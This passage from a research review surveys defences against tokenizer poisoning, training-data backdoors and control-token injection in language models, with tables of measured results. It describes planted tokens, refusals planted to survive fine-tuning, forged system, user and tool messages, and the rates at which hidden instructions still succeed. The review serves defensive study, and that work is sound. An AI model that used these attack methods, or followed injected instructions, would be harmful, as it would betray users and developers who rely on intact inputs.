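| Rule for choosing merges | Under-trained tokens among 646 tested | Bytes per token on new code |
|---|---|---|
| Frequency only (ordinary BPE) | 640 | 3.623 |
| Frequency × log repositories | 72 | 3.643 |
| Frequency, skipping pairs in fewer than 4 languages | 52 | 3.623 |
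| Frequency × log repositories × languages | 44 | 3.642 |

The new vocabularies encoded unseen code at least as compactly, and encoding works exactly as before. This is strong evidence that the defence works against accidental clutter from single repositories. But the paper reports no test of a deliberate attack, and an attacker can create more than one repository. With the logarithmic rule, a string in 10 repositories needs only four times as many copies as one in 10,000, since log 10,000 is four times log 10. A fixed minimum number of repositories is harder to get around, but it can't be very high. In tests on a single programming language, a minimum of 30 left too few merges to fill the vocabulary.

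The researchers suggest using documents or books as sources for ordinary text and advise leaving out the factor for languages. Counting websites would probably be safer than counting documents, because one site can publish any number of pages. But a small language may have only a few websites, so either rule could take tokens from the languages that most need them.

### Pruned and script-aware vocabularies

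*BPE Gets Picky* (2024) introduced Picky BPE, which removes a fragment from the vocabulary once later merges have made it useless. In the "zqx" example, it could remove "zq" and free its place for a real word, but the planted token itself would stay. *From Where Words Come* compared Picky BPE with ordinary BPE on program code. Picky BPE compressed the code slightly less well and took over a hundred times as long to encode it, although encoding time depends heavily on the software.

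Developers can also prune a finished vocabulary. *From Where Words Come* pruned an ordinary BPE tokenizer by removing the 2,000 tokens that looked most under-trained, without any loss of compression. Finding those tokens required a trained model, so a developer would have to prune after training or train a trial model first. Pruning by frequency alone is less precise, because a planted string may be more common than many real words.

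A script-aware tokenizer handles different writing systems separately. *Separate Before You Compress* (Darshana, 2026) describes a system that sends Sinhala and Devanagari text to a tokenizer that keeps syllables whole, and all other text to ordinary BPE. A shared numbering scheme keeps the two sets of token IDs apart. On mixed text in Sinhala, Hindi and English, the system used 36.7 per cent fewer tokens than OpenAI's tokenizer, though OpenAI's has to cover many more languages.

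If each part of the vocabulary has a fixed number of entries, English spam can't displace Sinhala words, but Sinhala spam still can. This is an inference from the design, not a test result. The system also replaces characters missing from its vocabulary with an unknown token, which brings back the lossy encoding that byte-level BPE avoids.

### Signatures and checks on released files

A signature lets a user verify that a tokenizer file hasn't changed since its publisher released it. *Tampered Tokenizers* (Holmes, 2026), an article from the security consultancy ControlPlane, explains how this works with software from the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF). The publisher's software computes a hash of every file in the model and signs the list of hashes. It also records in a public log who signed the list, when, and from which build process. Before loading the model, the user's software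 recomputes the hashes and checks the signature. Another program can stop any model that fails the check from starting on a company's servers.

Checking a signature would catch all three of Divyanshu's attacks if the change came after signing, because altering a single character changes the hash. This follows from well-understood cryptography, but Holmes reports no trial with altered tokenizers. A signature also doesn't prove that a file is harmless. An attacker can sign an altered model under their own name, and a volunteer who converts a model to GGUF creates a new file that the original signature doesn't cover. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang also recommend reproducible builds, which would let other people repeat a conversion and compare the results.

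Holmes says that the tools are ready and the problem is adoption. ControlPlane sells services in this field, so it has an interest in that view. The article's advice to limit which tools and credentials a model can use is still sensible, because it reduces the damage from an altered file that nobody notices.

Checking that text survives encoding and decoding is easier but weaker, since a tokenizer with the IDs of two words swapped would still pass. A better test would encode a fixed sample and compare the token IDs with those from a trusted copy, which would reveal the swap if the sample contained either word. The quarantine that Liu and colleagues describe is more suitable for transplanted tokens, together with a comparison of the base model's answers before and after the transplant.

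### Repairing a model after training

A developer who finds an under-trained token can split its text differently, as GlitchPatch does, or replace the token's embedding, for example with the average embedding of the smaller tokens that make up its text. Neither repair removes the effects of poisoned text on the rest of the network.

The survey *Evolving Safety Landscape of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (2026) describes defences that look for signs of a backdoor in a model, flag inputs that might trigger one, or retrain the model to behave normally. These methods need access to the weights and a small set of clean data. The survey gives no success rates for them.

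Training on clean data had mixed results against the backdoors in the earlier experiments, and *Poison Once, Refuse Forever* reports that its planted refusals survived further fine-tuning. So a developer who doesn't know the trigger or the planted behaviour can't rely on more clean training to remove the backdoor.

### Nameless Tokenization

Control-token collisions have a more exact remedy. *Nameless Tokenization* (Yang, Jang and Lim, September 2026) examined 256 widely downloaded chat tokenizers and found that all of them converted at least one control marker, when spelled out in a user's message, into its reserved ID. An attacker who can put text in a prompt, perhaps through a web page that the model reads, can therefore imitate the start of a new message.

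A common software setting is supposed to prevent this, but 56.6 per cent of the tokenizers remained vulnerable with it switched on. The setting covers only tokens that the developer has registered as special, and many developers hadn't registered the markers for tool calls and reasoning.

The new method from Yang and colleagues processes trusted and untrusted text separately. Tokenizers normally check text against a table of control markers before they apply BPE. The method empties that table in the copy of the tokenizer that handles messages, so this copy treats a typed marker as ordinary text. The software that formats the conversation inserts the real control IDs directly. The model and its vocabulary stay the same.

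The test used 16,415 generated variations of control markers, with changes such as different capitals, extra spaces and alternative Unicode forms. Without a defence, 27.3 per cent produced a reserved ID, compared with 5.1 per cent under the usual setting and none under nameless tokenization. That last result follows from the design, so it should also hold for strings outside the test. Filters that delete or replace known markers also blocked every string, but they altered the message. On 200 tasks that required the model to copy or inspect such markers, average accuracy was 59.9 per cent with nameless tokenization, 8.5 per cent with no defence and at most 24.1 per cent with a filter. Accuracy on ordinary tasks barely changed.

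Blocking the reserved IDs did much less to stop the attacks themselves. The researchers hid an instruction in the text and measured how often five models followed it.

| How the attacker introduced the instruction | No defence | Deleting markers | Nameless tokenization |
|---|---|---|---|
| No marker | 62.5% | 62.2% | 62.4% |
| Misspelled markers | 93.0% | 93.0% | 93.0% |
| Forged user message | 99.9% | 74.6% | 92.8% |
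| Forged system message | 46.9% | 64.5% | 68.0% |
| Forged tool result | 33.1% | 34.0% | 7.4% |

Misspelled markers worked almost as well as real ones, so the models mostly responded to text that looked like a new message. Forged system messages succeeded more often with the defence. The improvement for tool results was large, but only two models had a suitable format, and nearly all of the improvement came from one of them.

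Nameless tokenization helped more when the system message also told the model to treat the user's text as data. With that instruction, it reduced the success rate of forged user messages from 98.3 to 50.0 per cent with Llama 3.1 and from 99.0 to 23.3 per cent with Ministral 3. The method is therefore worth using for the collision it removes, but developers also need other defences against hidden instructions. They could use the same encoder on pretraining text to stop a tutorial from producing a false end-of-document signal, though the study didn't test this.

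### Models that read bytes directly

A model can also read bytes directly, without a learned vocabulary. Every string then has exactly one tokenization. There is no unknown token, although normalisation can still make different strings identical. An attacker can't plant a token, displace a word or transplant a vocabulary entry. Control tokens stay separate if the software gives them IDs outside the 256 byte values and never converts typed text into them.

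Languages still share some words, such as "pain", which has the same bytes in English and French. Invalid UTF-8 is also still possible. The main remaining risk is that poisoned text can teach a model a false claim or plant a backdoor, since the attacks in the training experiments didn't need a dedicated token. Someone could also still alter a chat template.

Alqahtani and colleagues argue that reading bytes moves the work of tokenizer design into the model, which has to learn words and their parts by itself. It also makes the input longer. At the 3.6 bytes per token measured for code, a byte model would process 3.6 times as many positions, and the computation for standard attention would grow about 13-fold because it compares every position with every other. Scripts that use two or three bytes per character make the sequences longer still. Some newer designs group bytes into patches to reduce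 the computation, but Alqahtani and colleagues consider the overhead a significant practical concern.

### Results and gaps

In the table, "none" means that the evidence discussed here includes no test against an attack.

| Defence | Stage | Attack tested | Result | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Page hashes, comment removal, snapshot comparison | Web text | None (proposed) | No measured result | May discard good text |
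| Standard English filters | Web text | Planted comments | 5.5% of extracted pages passed | Judge the page, not the comment |
| Rewriting by a model | Web text | Gibberish, repetition, harmful answers, false claims | About 1% of gibberish and 65% of claims survived | Natural-looking triggers untested |
| Multilingual quality classifier | Web text | None | Better benchmark scores | May favour well-written poison |
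| Anomaly detectors and a model as judge | Fine-tuning data | 100 poisoned examples | Most configurations found none | Pretraining data untested |
| Removing high-loss examples | Fine-tuning data | Planted refusals | Removed 48% of poison with half of the data | No better than chance |
| Shared-pattern filter | Image–text data | 19 attack configurations | Suppressed a range of attacks | Not tested on language model pretraining |
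| Counting sources in BPE | Vocabulary | None (accidental clutter only) | Under-trained tokens fell from 640 to 44 | Attackers with many sources; ordinary languages |
| Picky BPE | Vocabulary | None | Removes useless fragments | Keeps the planted token |
| Script-aware tokenizer | Vocabulary | None | 36.7% fewer tokens on mixed text | Displacement within a script |
| Signatures | Released files | None (follows from cryptography) | Reveal any change after signing | Malicious signers, conversions, low adoption |
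| Comparing token IDs with a trusted copy | Released files | None (proposed) | No measured result | Needs a trusted copy and a broad sample |
| Spectral filters on embeddings | Transplant | Planted token | Missed it | Behaviour checks may miss rare outputs |
| Further clean training | Finished model | Several backdoors | Mixed | Trigger and behaviour usually unknown |
| Nameless tokenization | Input | 16,415 altered markers | Reserved IDs fell from 27.3% to 0% | Forged user messages still worked 92.8% of the time |
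| Reading bytes directly | Model design | None | No learned vocabulary to poison | Poisoned text remains; longer sequences |
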